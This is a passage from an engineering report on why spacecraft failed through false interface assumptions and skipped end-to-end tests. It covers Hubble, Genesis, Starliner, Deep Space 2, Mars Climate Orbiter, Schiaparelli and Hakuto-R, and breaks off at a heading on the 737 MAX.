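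The lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place in a device whose spacings had to be correct to a hundredth of a millimetre. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), by a board under JPL's director, Lew Allen, gives the most likely reason. Technicians set the spacing by reflecting light off the end of a metal rod of known length. A cap on the rod had a small hole to centre the beam and an anti-reflective coating, but some of the coating had broken away beside the hole. The light probably reflected off this bare patch instead of the rod. The Board found this mistake easy to make when it repeated the procedure with the original equipment. The wrong measurement also put the lens beyond the range of its adjusting screws, and somebody added spacers to make it fit.

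Hubble's polished mirror matched the template to within 0.014 of a wavelength of light, which was more accurate than the contract required. But its true shape was wrong by about 0.4 of a wavelength, ten times the tolerance.

Perkin-Elmer had two other instruments that showed the error:

| Instrument | Its accuracy (wavelengths) | What it showed | Why the company discounted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse null corrector, which imitates a perfect mirror | 0.14 | A distortion in the main device's readings | Staff blamed errors in this instrument's own lens spacing |
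| Refractive null corrector, made only of lenses | 0.02 | The same kind of distortion in the finished mirror | Staff thought it less precise than the main device |

The company wanted a measurement accurate to 0.01 of a wavelength, which neither of these instruments could provide. But either was accurate enough to detect the error, which was about three times the first instrument's inaccuracy and twenty times the second's. The Board thought the company ignored any less accurate check because it trusted the main device.

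NASA had also accepted a plan with no optical test of the complete telescope's image quality. A fully accurate test would have required a flat mirror as large as Hubble's main mirror, and then a spherical mirror about 15% larger to check the flat one. The Board estimated that the test would have cost about as much as the telescope's whole optical assembly. Engineers believed that each mirror had already beaten its specification, so a less accurate test would be meaningless.

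Instead, they relied on tests of each mirror and on careful assembly. They looked through the assembled telescope only to check where it focused, using an opening about 0.3 metres wide, or roughly 2% of the mirror's area. The Board thought careful analysis of this test "might have" revealed the fault, though the telescope was lying on its side and sagged under its own weight.

A full test of Hubble would certainly have shown the error, since the telescope's first pictures did. After launch, 70% of a star's light fell within a radius of 0.7 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree) instead of the specified 0.1. A much cheaper test would also have found an error this large. An advisory group suggested simple checks of this kind late in the project, but managers did not seriously consider them, mainly because nobody thought such a mistake was likely.

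Hubble is therefore a better argument for a second, independent test than for an end-to-end one. NASA had paid for a backup mirror, which Eastman Kodak made using two null correctors of different designs. The Board said that either this mirror or Kodak's instruments could have served as a cross-check.

### Genesis: a centrifuge test that became a drawing check

The Genesis capsule collected particles from the solar wind and returned to Earth on 8 September 2004. Switches were supposed to sense its deceleration in the atmosphere. In each switch, a plunger on a spring touches an electrical contact when the deceleration reaches 3 g, three times the acceleration due to gravity. When the deceleration falls below 3 g, the plunger springs back and starts a timer that fires the first parachute 5.7 seconds later. The switches were mounted the wrong way round, so the deceleration could never push the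 plungers onto the contacts. The capsule hit the desert at 311 kilometres per hour.

Genesis carried two electronics units, and either one could have released the parachute. Each had two switches, and both had to close, so that one faulty switch could not fire the parachute early. NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report* concluded that technicians had installed the switches according to the drawings and that the drawings were wrong. As with Ariane's inertial units, the second unit could not protect against a design error that both shared.

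The design came from Stardust, an earlier capsule that was still in space. But engineers had moved the switches to a different circuit card, which Young and Novack say was on shock mounts that would reduce false triggering. The requirement, copied from Stardust, was that the system respond to "descending X axial deceleration", but it did not specify which direction that was for the electronics box.

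Lockheed Martin had planned to spin the box in a centrifuge to check the switches' direction. This would not have needed extreme equipment. At radius r and rotation rate ω, a centrifuge produces an acceleration of ω²r, so for 3 g on an arm of one metre

ω = √(3 × 9.8 / 1) ≈ 5.4 radians per second, or about 52 turns a minute

The engineer responsible for the box replaced the test with an inspection, comparing the Genesis drawings with Stardust's. He was an electrical engineer without the background to read complex mechanical drawings, and he made a mistake. Managers learned of the change from one line in two presentations, which stated that the test had "moved to unit test" and that a separate test was unnecessary. The unit test checked only that current flowed through the switches, but the managers assumed it would also check the switches' direction. Nobody remembered discussing the line.

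That line is the only recorded reason for dropping the test. The Board also blamed the project's confidence in heritage and its fixed budget, which carried a threat of cancellation if costs overran. In *Genesis*, Ellis's article for a NASA magazine, the Board's chairman, Michael Ryschkewitsch, explained that some of the team understood that the repackaged electronics no longer had Stardust's heritage, while others did not. One group verified that the switches moved, and another took this to mean that full testing was complete.

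The centrifuge would almost certainly have revealed the error if whoever mounted the box on the arm had worked out the direction of deceleration from the capsule, not from the box's drawings. If they had got the direction wrong, the inverted switches would have closed and the test would have passed. Putting the box in the capsule's structure, or a copy of it, would have made that mistake less likely.

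Young and Novack list similar earlier mistakes, including one on the Galileo probe, which entered Jupiter's atmosphere in 1995 with two of its acceleration switches cross-wired. Its parachute opened at the wrong altitude, but the mission still succeeded.

### Starliner: testing a long flight in pieces

Boeing's Starliner capsule first flew in December 2019, without a crew. After separating from its Atlas V rocket, it was supposed to fire its thrusters to reach orbit and then travel to the space station. The software timed this burn using a clock reading copied from the rocket. The rocket sets its clock correctly only once the last phase of the countdown begins, but NASA found that Starliner had copied the reading before then. Starliner's clock was wrong by 11 hours, so the capsule behaved as if it were at another point in the mission and the burn did not happen as planned. Boeing had to cancel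 the docking.

The clocks on Starliner and its rocket both worked, but Starliner's software needed the rocket's time to be valid at every reading, and that time was valid only from a certain moment. As with the water tank's sensor and controller, the mismatch was in what a number meant, although here the meaning depended on when the software read it.

Boeing had tested Starliner's electronics together with the rocket's. According to Aerospace America's *Complete findings from NASA-Boeing review coming next week*, Boeing sent Starliner's flight computers to the rocket's manufacturer, United Launch Alliance, to simulate the launch. But that simulation stopped just after separation. Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, said that a run from launch to docking takes more than a day and that the team thought it more logical to test the mission in smaller pieces, SpaceNews reported. He denied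 that the team had knowingly taken shortcuts.

Testing in pieces relies on an extra assumption. Suppose engineers test launch and then, separately, the flight to the station. They have to choose the state in which the second test begins, including the time on the clock. Both tests can pass while the real launch leaves the spacecraft in a state that the second test never used. For the pieces to add up, every state in which one phase can end has to be among the states from which somebody has tested the next:

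possible end states of phase 1 ⊆ tested start states of phase 2

Mulholland said that the joint simulation would have revealed the missed burn if it had continued to the first burn. That seems right if the simulation also reproduced the countdown's invalid clock, which it presumably did, since he says the timing was already corrupt.

Starliner had a second fault. Its service module carries thrusters and separates from the crew module shortly before re-entry. The thruster controller needed one map of valves and thrusters while the modules were joined and another after they separated, but the documents defining the interface listed only the first. With the wrong map, the service module could have hit the crew module after separating.

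Engineers did not test the software with the real controller, because another team was using it to fire the service module's thrusters. They used an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware, but the emulator did not reveal the missing map. SpaceNews does not report how Boeing built the emulator, but one based on the same documents would have had the same gap, just as Ariane's simulated inertial units reflected their designers' assumptions about failure. Testing with the real controller would probably have revealed the fault, but only if the test had continued past separation.

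Boeing might not have found the valve fault if the first burn had gone well. After the clock error caused Starliner to miss that burn, Boeing's engineers searched the rest of the software for similar problems, found the fault, and sent a correction about three hours before landing.

An end-to-end test on the ground could easily have missed a third problem. Starliner's radio link failed intermittently, 37 times in all, 36 of them over northern Europe and Russia. NASA attributed the failures to radio interference. A laboratory test could have included interference, but only if somebody had thought to add it at the right strength.

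A joint review team listed 61 corrective actions, including more end-to-end tests and emulators closer to the real hardware. Boeing also promised to simulate every flight from launch to docking and from undocking to landing. NASA classed the Starliner flight as a "high visibility close call", an event that could have become a serious accident.

### Starliner since 2019

Starliner flew again without a crew in 2022 and carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024. According to Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*, the 2024 flight was meant to last 8 to 14 days, but NASA extended it to 93 after propulsion problems, and the capsule came back empty. The astronauts returned after about nine months in space.

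In February 2026 NASA published an investigation of Starliner's crewed flight and said the capsule had faced challenges on its uncrewed flights too. ARY News' *Boeing Starliner test flight labeled top-level mishap by NASA* (2026) reports that the investigators found a combination of hardware failures, gaps in qualification, leadership mistakes and cultural breakdowns. The capsule had temporarily lost some of its ability to manoeuvre as it approached the station. NASA classified the flight as a "Type A mishap", its most serious class, because of that loss of control and the financial consequences. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026) notes that the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia are in the same class. NASA also gave the Genesis crash a Type A board, so the class covers very different amounts of harm.

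Starliner's 2024 problems were in the propulsion system, and the tests Boeing promised in 2020 were mainly simulations of the flight software. Running the software from launch to docking can reveal a wrong clock, but it can show how a real thruster behaves in space only if the engineers already know enough to simulate it.

### Deep Space 2: fifty tests of parts

The two Deep Space 2 probes that travelled with Mars Polar Lander were designed to crash into the ground, each inside a brittle shell that would shatter on impact. A round-nosed front section would bury itself in the soil, while the rear section, with the batteries and radio, stayed near the surface, connected to it by a flexible cable. Engineers could not calculate such an impact reliably, so they fired prototypes into the ground and strengthened whatever broke. They did this more than 50 times but never with a complete probe. Engineers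 received no signal from either probe at Mars, and JPL's investigators could not establish why.

The project did not test a whole probe because of cost, schedule and technical difficulty. It had no air gun suitable for firing a probe in its shell. Engineers had also abandoned the original radio design late in development, and the project saw no way to test the replacement in an impact without missing the launch. Managers knew the testing was incomplete. Two peer reviews accepted this, and senior management at JPL and NASA agreed to the launch.

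Each missing test had a substitute:

- Engineers fired the rear section at a flat plate of shell material to imitate its collision with the shell.
- They tested prototype radio parts, many of which did not work electrically, so they could check mainly whether the parts stayed attached.
- They ran impact tests with the electronics switched off.
- They accepted the flight batteries because an earlier batch of identical cells had survived.

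The battery evidence was thin. In the earlier batch, one cell out of eight suffered internal damage, though it did not fail completely. Each probe carried eight cells. If every cell had a one in eight chance of such damage, the chance that a probe would have at least one damaged cell is

1 − (7/8)⁸ ≈ 66%

The investigators reasonably concluded that eight cells were too few to qualify the batteries, although one case in eight is a poor estimate of the real rate and a damaged cell might still have worked.

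JPL's investigators considered four causes plausible: the probes bounced off the ground, the electronics or batteries failed on impact, the thin Martian air broke down electrically around the antenna's sharp tips, or a probe landed on its side and could not transmit properly. An impact test of a complete, working probe would have addressed the second cause, but it would have addressed the first only if the engineers had chosen the right ground, such as ice or a hard surface under loose dust. The third required testing the antenna in a low-pressure chamber, and the fourth required testing it on its side. Neither of those tests needed a complete probe.

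Testing the whole system and testing it under realistic conditions are separate requirements, although "test as you fly" combines them. The project fell short on both. The antenna problem would have been easier to address, because engineers could have tested the antenna by itself in a chamber.

### The objections

Cost is the most common objection to such tests, but its weight varies a lot between these cases. For Hubble, a test at full accuracy would have cost as much as the assembly it was meant to check, and rejecting it was defensible. The Genesis test, a spin in a centrifuge, would have been cheap, but it would still have competed with other work, and the project had a reserve of only 7.2% of its budget at its main design review. The Genesis board thought that having fewer failed missions would save enough to pay for more thorough checks, but gave no figures.

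Young and Novack do give figures. They start with a one in 1,000 chance that somebody makes an error and add a test that misses one error in 100, which leaves

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

Multiplying like this is valid only if the test fails for reasons unrelated to the original error. The checks on Genesis and Hubble did not meet this condition. The Genesis engineer judged the new design by its similarity to the old one, and Hubble's opticians tested the mirror with the same instrument that had guided the polishing, so their test could not reveal the instrument's error. In such cases the second factor may be close to 1.

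Young and Novack also count eight known American errors of direction or wiring since 1986, in fewer than 1,000 launches, although their table seems to list only seven. The real number is probably higher, because mistakes caught on the ground seldom get into such lists. Incomplete records are also a problem for the argument in this section. Engineers skip many tests, and nobody investigates the flights that then go well, so we can't tell from the accidents how often a skipped test would have found anything.

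Some tests damage or destroy the hardware. Deep Space 2 is the extreme case, since a probe used in an impact test can't then be flown. Even ordinary electrical checks were impossible once a probe was in its shell, because reaching it would have destroyed the assembly. The usual solution is to test a spare, but the flight unit may differ from it. Often engineers can stop just before the destructive step. A test of Genesis could have measured the signal to the parachute's explosive charge without setting the charge off.

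Other conditions are hard to create on Earth. Gravity distorted Hubble during its focus test, and no laboratory has Mars's soil. This is a strong objection to requiring a perfect copy of the flight, but a weaker one to a test that reproduces only the condition that matters. A centrifuge doesn't reproduce the heat or buffeting of atmospheric entry, but it would have been good enough to test Genesis's switches.

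The hardest objection to answer is that a full test can pass when it should fail, because the test set-up is itself an assembly of parts that rest on assumptions. When technicians opened Mars Polar Lander's legs with the real software running, miswired sensors hid the fault. Hubble's mirror passed its main test because the test instrument was wrong. It helps to write down beforehand what good and bad results would look like, and to make sure the test can fail, for instance by introducing a fault on purpose. The Hubble board found that most of Perkin-Elmer's optical test procedures did not specify the expected result.

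Chance is another reason why a fault may escape. If a fault shows up in a fraction p of runs, the probability of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Genesis's switches would have failed every time, so a single test would have been enough. One realistic descent test of Mars Polar Lander would have had about an 88% chance of showing its fault, by the estimate given earlier. If a fault appears in one run out of eight, a single test has only a 12.5% chance of showing it, and reaching 95% takes 23 tests. End-to-end tests are therefore good at finding design errors but poor at finding rare faults, since few projects can afford 23 complete spacecraft.

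### What partial tests can show

Nobody can test everything as it will fly, so engineers have to choose substitutes. The ones in these cases can support different claims:

| Substitute | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to an earlier design or batch (Genesis, Deep Space 2 batteries) | The earlier one worked where it was used | The effect of anything that changed |
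| Separate tests of each phase (Starliner) | Each phase works from the starting state that engineers chose | Whether the previous phase leaves that state |
| An emulator (Starliner) | The software works with the hardware's documented behaviour | Behaviour missing from the documents |
| Impact tests of separate parts (Deep Space 2) | Each part survives alone | Damage that parts do to one another, or failures while they are running |
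| A less accurate check of the whole (suggested for Hubble) | No large error | Small errors |

Hubble's managers passed over the only option that would have tested the complete telescope, mainly because they did not expect a large error. But the errors in all three missions were large enough for a crude test to reveal. Hubble's mirror was ten times outside its tolerance and blurred its images, Genesis crashed because four switches faced backwards, and a clock that was 11 hours wrong cut Starliner's first flight short. A crude test of Starliner could have skipped most of the uneventful day between launch and docking, as long as it carried the clock over from one phase to the next instead of resetting it.

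No similarly simple test would clearly have caught the Deep Space 2 failure. The parts had survived their tests, and the failure may have taken only a few milliseconds and depended on the particular ground the probes hit. JPL's investigators recommended using the spare radio for an impact test and including the shell in any future impact tests.

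## Which kinds of interface assumption fail repeatedly?

A test of the whole system can expose a wrong assumption, but engineers have a better chance of finding one if they know what to look for. The false assumptions in the accidents so far were of seven kinds:

- Range: how large or small a value can become. Ariane 5's engineers believed that the horizontal bias would fit into 16 bits.
- Persistence: how long a signal or flag lasts. Mars Polar Lander probably kept a brief false signal in memory for a minute.
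- Meaning: what a value stands for, including its units and direction. Genesis's switches faced the wrong way.
- Phase: when a value is valid or a function should run. Starliner read its rocket's clock too early.
- Failure behaviour: what a neighbour does when it breaks. The water tank's controller needed a dead sensor to read zero.
- Human response: what a person will notice and do, and how fast. Boeing expected pilots to respond to MCAS within three seconds.
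- Surroundings: who or what will be there. Uber's software did not expect people to cross a road away from a crosswalk.

Most accidents involve more than one kind of false interface assumption. In the classification below, the primary kind is the assumption that took effect first, and the secondary kind is the one that did most to turn the resulting error into a loss. The classification also includes three more space accidents.

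### Mars Climate Orbiter: a written rule that a program broke

NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999. Flywheels controlled which way the spacecraft pointed, and they gradually sped up as they countered the pressure of sunlight on its lopsided solar array. To slow them, the spacecraft fired small thrusters, which also pushed it slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file for the navigators.

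According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required thruster data in newton-seconds, but the ground software wrote it in pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software calculated the effect of each thruster firing as about 22% of its real size.

The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to turn the spacecraft 180 degrees every day to cancel the effect of sunlight, then dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

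The Mars Climate Orbiter's last course correction, on 15 September, aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. Over the next week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it fell to 110. The spacecraft could survive an approach as low as 80 kilometres. After the loss, a recalculation with the correct units gave 57 kilometres.

The error was therefore about 170 kilometres. If it grew in proportion to the number of firings, which is only a rough assumption, thrusters firing at the expected rate would have caused an error of

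170/14 to 170/10, or about 12 to 17 kilometres

and the spacecraft would probably have survived.

The spacecraft's own computer did the same calculation correctly and sent its results to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. Comparing the two sets of figures early might have revealed the error. The navigators noticed in April 1999, within a week of starting to use the files, that the data understated the pushes. But radio tracking measures speed only along the line to Earth, and most of each push was at right angles to that line.

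In contract terms, the navigators' assumption was in writing and they were entitled to rely on it. The ground program broke its guarantee so, by this account, a component failed. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) blames the verification process for not confirming that the software met its requirements.

Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* reports a different explanation, which came from the developers. They had started from software for an earlier orbiter, Mars Global Surveyor. Its programmers had correctly included the factor of 4.45 but buried it in an equation without a clear comment. When the team changed the equation because the new spacecraft had thrusters of a different size, they did not recognise the factor. The thruster manufacturer supplied its equations in English units. If this is right, an unwritten assumption did fail, one step earlier, between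 the manufacturer and the programmers.

Leveson also mentions James Oberg's claim in IEEE Spectrum that JPL never specified the units. Oberg was probably wrong, because the developers said the specification required metric units even though they had a motive to agree with him.

### Schiaparelli: a flag that stayed up too long

Schiaparelli, a lander that ESA sent to Mars as a test for a later mission, crashed at about 150 metres per second on 19 October 2016 after its engines stopped 3.7 kilometres above the ground. The inquiry had data that the lander transmitted during its descent. The inquiry's chair, Tolker-Nielsen, reports the findings in *ExoMars 2016* (2017).

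Schiaparelli calculated its orientation by adding up the rotation that its gyroscopes measured. They could measure only up to a certain rate, and above that rate the motion-sensing unit raised a saturation flag. While the flag was up, the guidance software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum rate. In fact, the opening parachute had set it swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second. The error in the calculated orientation was therefore roughly

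maximum rate × time the flag stayed up

The project believed that the flag lasted 15 milliseconds. Nobody recorded the real duration when accepting the unit or tested it afterwards. A reasonable round figure for the maximum rate is 200 degrees a second, since simulations before the flight had produced rates above 150 and engineers thought the maximum left enough margin. At that rate, a 15-millisecond flag would have caused an error of 3 degrees. The real error was about 165 degrees, which implies that the flag lasted about 0.8 seconds, more than 50 times as long as the project believed.

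Nothing happened for nearly a minute. Then the radar came on and measured the distance r to the ground along the lander's axis. The software converted this to an altitude using the lander's tilt from the vertical, θ:

altitude = r × cos θ

With a tilt of 165 degrees, a distance of 3.7 kilometres becomes an altitude of about −3.6 kilometres, well below the ground.

The software also checked the radar against its own estimates and found a mismatch. After more than five seconds it used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it. The designers had planned for a faulty radar but not for a wrong orientation. Because the calculated altitude was so low, the software released the parachute and started the thrusters, then stopped them after 3 seconds, when ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* says they should have fired for 30.

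The inquiry found that the motion unit and the radar had both worked and that the software had performed as expected. As with Ariane 5, engineers could not feed artificial motion into the real unit on the ground, so they left the unit out of the closed-loop tests. The prime contractor, not the unit's supplier, had written the model used in simulations. Tolker-Nielsen thinks the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds.

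Separately, the project's simulator ignored how the parachute canopy's area changes at supersonic speed, and those changes alone could have caused the violent swinging. When JPL ran its more detailed model after the crash, many of the simulated landings exceeded the gyroscopes' limit.

### Hakuto-R: a correct reading that software rejected

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023 and published its analysis of the flight data a month later (ispace, 2023). On the way to the landing site, the lander crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 kilometres high, and its altitude reading rose sharply because the ground had dropped away. The gap between this reading and the software's own altitude estimate was larger than the designers had expected, so a filter treated the reading as a sensor fault, and the software ignored the sensor from then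 on. The designers had added the filter to keep the lander stable if the sensor broke.

The software calculated an altitude of zero when the lander was about 5 kilometres up. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, confirms from the company's briefing that the laser rangefinder had measured the crater's depth correctly.

ispace does not explain how a 3-kilometre cliff led to a 5-kilometre error. Once the software was ignoring the sensor, it had lost its check on any other errors in the estimate, and these may account for the difference.

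ispace moved the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation* says that the company thought the new site, Atlas crater, would be more interesting. ispace admits that its simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route.

### The classification applied

Deep Space 2 is missing from this table because nobody knows what failed.

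| Accident | Primary kind | Secondary kind | Where the choice is arguable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Range: the bias fits into 16 bits | Failure behaviour: an error means a hardware fault in one unit | Phase, since alignment was still running after lift-off |
| Mars Polar Lander | Persistence: two matching readings rule out a brief false signal | Phase: reading the sensors before the legs open does no harm | Meaning, since "has been on" can refer to now or earlier |
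| 737 MAX | Failure behaviour: a bad sensor causes one nose-down movement and no other alarms | Human response: crews correct it within seconds | The order, since the design relied on crews from the start |
| Uber | Surroundings: nobody crosses away from a crosswalk | Human response: the operator is watching | Persistence, since the prediction stage needed labels that lasted |
| Hubble | Meaning: the reflected light comes from the end of the rod | None | Whether this is an interface accident, since the mirror violated its specification |
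| Genesis | Meaning: the drawings show the switches the right way round | Failure behaviour: the second unit works if the first does not | Whether the fault lay inside one component |
| Starliner (2019) | Phase: the rocket's clock is valid when Starliner reads it | Meaning: the reading is the mission time | The order, since the two are hard to separate |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Meaning: the file is in newton-seconds | Range: the thrusters seldom fire | Whether to count it, since a guarantee failed |
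| Schiaparelli | Range: the lander turns slower than the gyroscopes' limit | Persistence: the flag lasts 15 milliseconds | The order, since the inquiry called the flag the "fundamental cause" |
| Hakuto-R | Surroundings: the route has no large cliff | Failure behaviour: a large jump means a broken sensor | Range, since the filter had a numerical limit |

Assumptions about meaning and failure behaviour appear four times each, assumptions about range three times, and the other kinds twice each. With only ten accidents and so many arguable choices, these differences are too small to rank the kinds.

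Assumptions about failure behaviour are mostly secondary, however, and this seems to be more than chance. On Ariane 5, Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R, the designers had written software to cope with broken hardware, but the hardware was working. Ariane 5's inertial reference units shut down, Schiaparelli's software treated only the radar as possibly faulty, and Hakuto-R's software rejected readings from a good sensor. In each case the response to a supposed fault made things worse or left the real error in place.

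Human response appears in only two accidents, but those are the only two in which somebody sat at the controls.

### What published counts add

Published counts use different categories. In 1993 Robyn Lutz studied 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She classed 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors as safety-related, together 54% of the total. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (acolyer, 2017) summarizes her results.

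Lutz sorted the safety-related software errors on Voyager and Galileo by what the program did wrong. Functions that were present but incorrect made up 52% of Voyager's errors and 47% of Galileo's. The rest fell into three categories, including interface faults (incorrect interactions with other components) and missing required operations. The missing operation was often a check that input data was reasonable. In the classification above, many of these errors would count as false assumptions about a neighbouring component, so Lutz's interface category probably understates how common such assumptions were.

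Lutz traced the interface faults overwhelmingly to poor communication between teams rather than within them. Mars Polar Lander's leg tests and Mars Climate Orbiter's cancelled daily turn fit this pattern well. *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (1991) found a similar pattern in about 700 errors from four commercial measuring and control products. Two of the four main error mechanisms it identified were misunderstandings of hardware or software interface specifications.

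Leveson studied five spacecraft accidents, including Ariane 5 and both 1999 Mars losses, and concluded that in most cases the components met their specifications and the combination caused the disaster. She cites Lutz's data in support. Her conclusion is a judgement from reading accident reports, not a count, and some of those reports barely investigated how the software was written.

The most recent count, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. In 85% of them, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping. Prokop, the NASA software specialist who led the review, judged that extra code could have prevented 40% of them. That code was usually missing because nobody had foreseen the situation. Unexpected sensor input caused 15% of the incidents.

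Six accidents appear both in Prokop's list and in the table above. She attributes three of them to sensor input (Mars Polar Lander, the 737 MAX and Hakuto-R), two to code (Ariane 5 and Starliner) and one to data (Mars Climate Orbiter). Sensor input therefore accounts for half of these accidents, compared with 15% of her full list. Six cases are weak evidence, but a report on parts that did not fit together would naturally include more accidents that began with misleading input.

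Prokop describes several of her categories as subjective, and her placement of the 737 MAX is hard to accept. She lists it among the "unknown-unknowns", situations that a project could not reasonably have foreseen, but Boeing already had a record of angle-of-attack failures and could have simulated one in full.

### Why famous accidents make a biased list

Prokop's teams spent two years looking for every credibly documented incident, but their list does not include the lost Mars lander Schiaparelli, whose inquiry report had been public since 2017. A search that missed Schiaparelli probably missed far more of the small failures that nobody outside the project heard about.

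Such failures can stay hidden when a mission succeeds. Tolker-Nielsen says that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the project would probably never have identified the other root causes. The faulty parachute model and the one-sided radar check would have remained, but Schiaparelli would be on record as a success, and a later project might have cited it as heritage.

Lutz's data has the opposite bias, because it covers only errors that engineers caught before launch. Accident lists contain the errors that testing missed. If a kind of assumption is common in her data but rare among accidents, tests may be good at catching it.

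Eight of the ten accidents in the table involved spacecraft or rockets. Space agencies publish long inquiries, and a spacecraft with one chance to land cannot recover from an error that a factory could fix the next day. Most of these vehicles also carried no crew, so a similar table for hospitals or chemical plants would probably have many more entries for human response.

### Which kinds a document review can catch

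A document review compares what each side has written about an interface. A joint run connects the real components, or good copies of them, and operates them together. They are good at finding different things:

| Kind | Document review | Joint run |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Finds a mismatch if both sides give numbers | Finds it if the run reaches the extreme value |
| Persistence | Finds little unless somebody has written down how long the signal lasts | Finds it if the run continues until something uses the old signal |
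| Meaning | Finds documents that disagree, but not a product that departs from them | Usually finds it on the first run, if somebody knows the right answer |
| Phase | Finds it if the documents say when a value is valid | Finds it if the run crosses from one phase to the next |
| Failure behaviour | Finds a mismatch if both sides describe failures | Finds nothing unless somebody causes a failure |
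| Human response | Finds that the design relies on a person | Shows what people do if they don't know what is coming |
| Surroundings | Finds that a route, site or use has changed | Finds it if the run includes the new conditions |

Reviewers needed to look at a real output file, not just the documents, to find Mars Climate Orbiter's unit error, because the specification gave the correct units. The error was the same in every thruster firing, so checking one firing with a known result would have been enough.

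A reviewer can check assumptions about failure behaviour just by asking the supplier what the unit sends after a fault and asking the designers of the neighbouring unit what they expect to receive.

Engineers can check some interface assumptions by testing a single component. For example, they could have spun Schiaparelli's motion unit on a turntable faster than its limit and timed how long its saturation flag lasted. But somebody had to know that the answer mattered to another component.

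The range assumption on Schiaparelli was harder to test. The project had cancelled a high-altitude parachute drop, but Tolker-Nielsen's inquiry concluded that the drop would not have revealed the problem, because it would have been subsonic and the parachute opened on Mars at about twice the speed of sound. The inquiry instead recommended worst-case analysis, in which engineers set the most influential values to their expected extremes and check whether the design survives. For Schiaparelli, that would have meant simulating a saturated gyroscope even though nobody expected one.

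Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, argue that engineers keep discovering requirements after a complex system enters service. If so, some false assumptions will survive every review and test run, and the system has to detect them while operating. The Schiaparelli inquiry recommended checks for this purpose, such as having the software reject a negative altitude or a drop from 3.7 kilometres to below ground in one second.

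The first check is safe because no lander can be underground. The second resembles the filter that caused Hakuto-R to crash by rejecting an altitude that did not fit, so it would need an exception for cliffs. Hakuto-R's software might have recovered if it had started using the sensor again after a long run of steady readings. But the faulty sensor on Lion Air 610 gave steady readings too, so the software would also need a third source, such as the time since the descent began or a map of the ground below.

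## Why did reviews and certification not find the assumptions?

Lutz traced most interface faults on two NASA spacecraft to poor communication between teams. If the same is true of the accidents in this report, then in each case somebody already knew the fact that mattered, but the people making the decision did not. The four main cases look like this:

| Accident | The fact | Who held it | Who needed it | What separated them |
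|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | How fast the new rocket gains horizontal speed | Trajectory engineers | Whoever decided which variables to protect | An agreement to leave the trajectory out of the inertial unit's specification |
| Mars Polar Lander | The leg sensors give brief false signals | Mechanical engineers | Software designers | A requirements document that didn't mention the signals |
| 737 MAX | MCAS could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6 | Boeing | The regulator's staff | Delegated approval, and documents that nobody updated |
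| Uber | The operator was not watching the road | The operator | Her managers | A decision to put one person in each car and rarely check on her |

The hypothesis fits some of these cases better than others.

### Ariane 5: a decision with many owners

Nobody knew that the horizontal bias would overflow. The trajectory engineers knew the rocket's speed and the programmers knew the 16-bit limit, but nobody combined these facts. The contract boundary can't fully explain this, because the partners had jointly decided which variables to protect.

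The Lions Board called the review process a contributory factor. Reviewers had not fully analysed the limits of the alignment software or realised that the tests would not expose them. The Board wanted future reviews to include people from outside the project, and it wanted reviewers to "consider the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been made". It also asked for clear-cut authority among the partners, which suggests that when partners make decisions jointly, each can assume that another has done the calculations.

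### Mars Polar Lander: half the money and ten people

The project had to deliver a lander for about half of what Mars Pathfinder, NASA's successful 1997 lander, had cost. According to NASA's independent assessment team, Pathfinder cost about 200 million dollars to develop, while Mars Polar Lander and its sister orbiter together cost about 190 million and carried three times as much science. The team judged the pair underfunded by at least 30%, so a realistic budget would have been roughly 250 million dollars or more.

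JPL therefore managed the work with about ten people and relied on Lockheed Martin's engineers, so its own line managers had almost no involvement. Much of Lockheed Martin's development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. Many key technical areas had only one person. JPL's investigators judged that this workload contributed to a breakdown in communication between groups and left people too little time to think through the side effects of daily decisions.

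The project had enough reviews, and most were thorough, but when a reviewer raised a concern, the project usually accepted Lockheed Martin's answer without an independent technical check. The manager of the flight system also chaired all the subsystem reviews, a job that normally went to an outside expert. The investigators reopened some of the reviewers' concerns and found that they were the right ones, but that the project had not always dealt with them.

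The fault-tree analysis before the landing shows a limit of the hypothesis. The specialists who accepted Lockheed Martin's account of the touchdown software had asked the right people, but those people described what they meant the software to do and did not know that it did something else. After the loss, investigators used a fault tree again, and this time it led them to read the code, where they found a second error that could have stopped the lander from switching to its backup radio receiver. They had more time and a stronger motive than the first group, but reading the code probably mattered too.

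Communication was also poor higher up. NASA headquarters thought it was giving JPL objectives and constraints, but JPL's managers took them as fixed orders that ruled out any increase in cost. JPL responded enthusiastically to please its customer, and headquarters took this as agreement that the plan was feasible. Lockheed Martin's senior managers did not formally report risks to JPL.

### The 737 MAX: what the regulator knew

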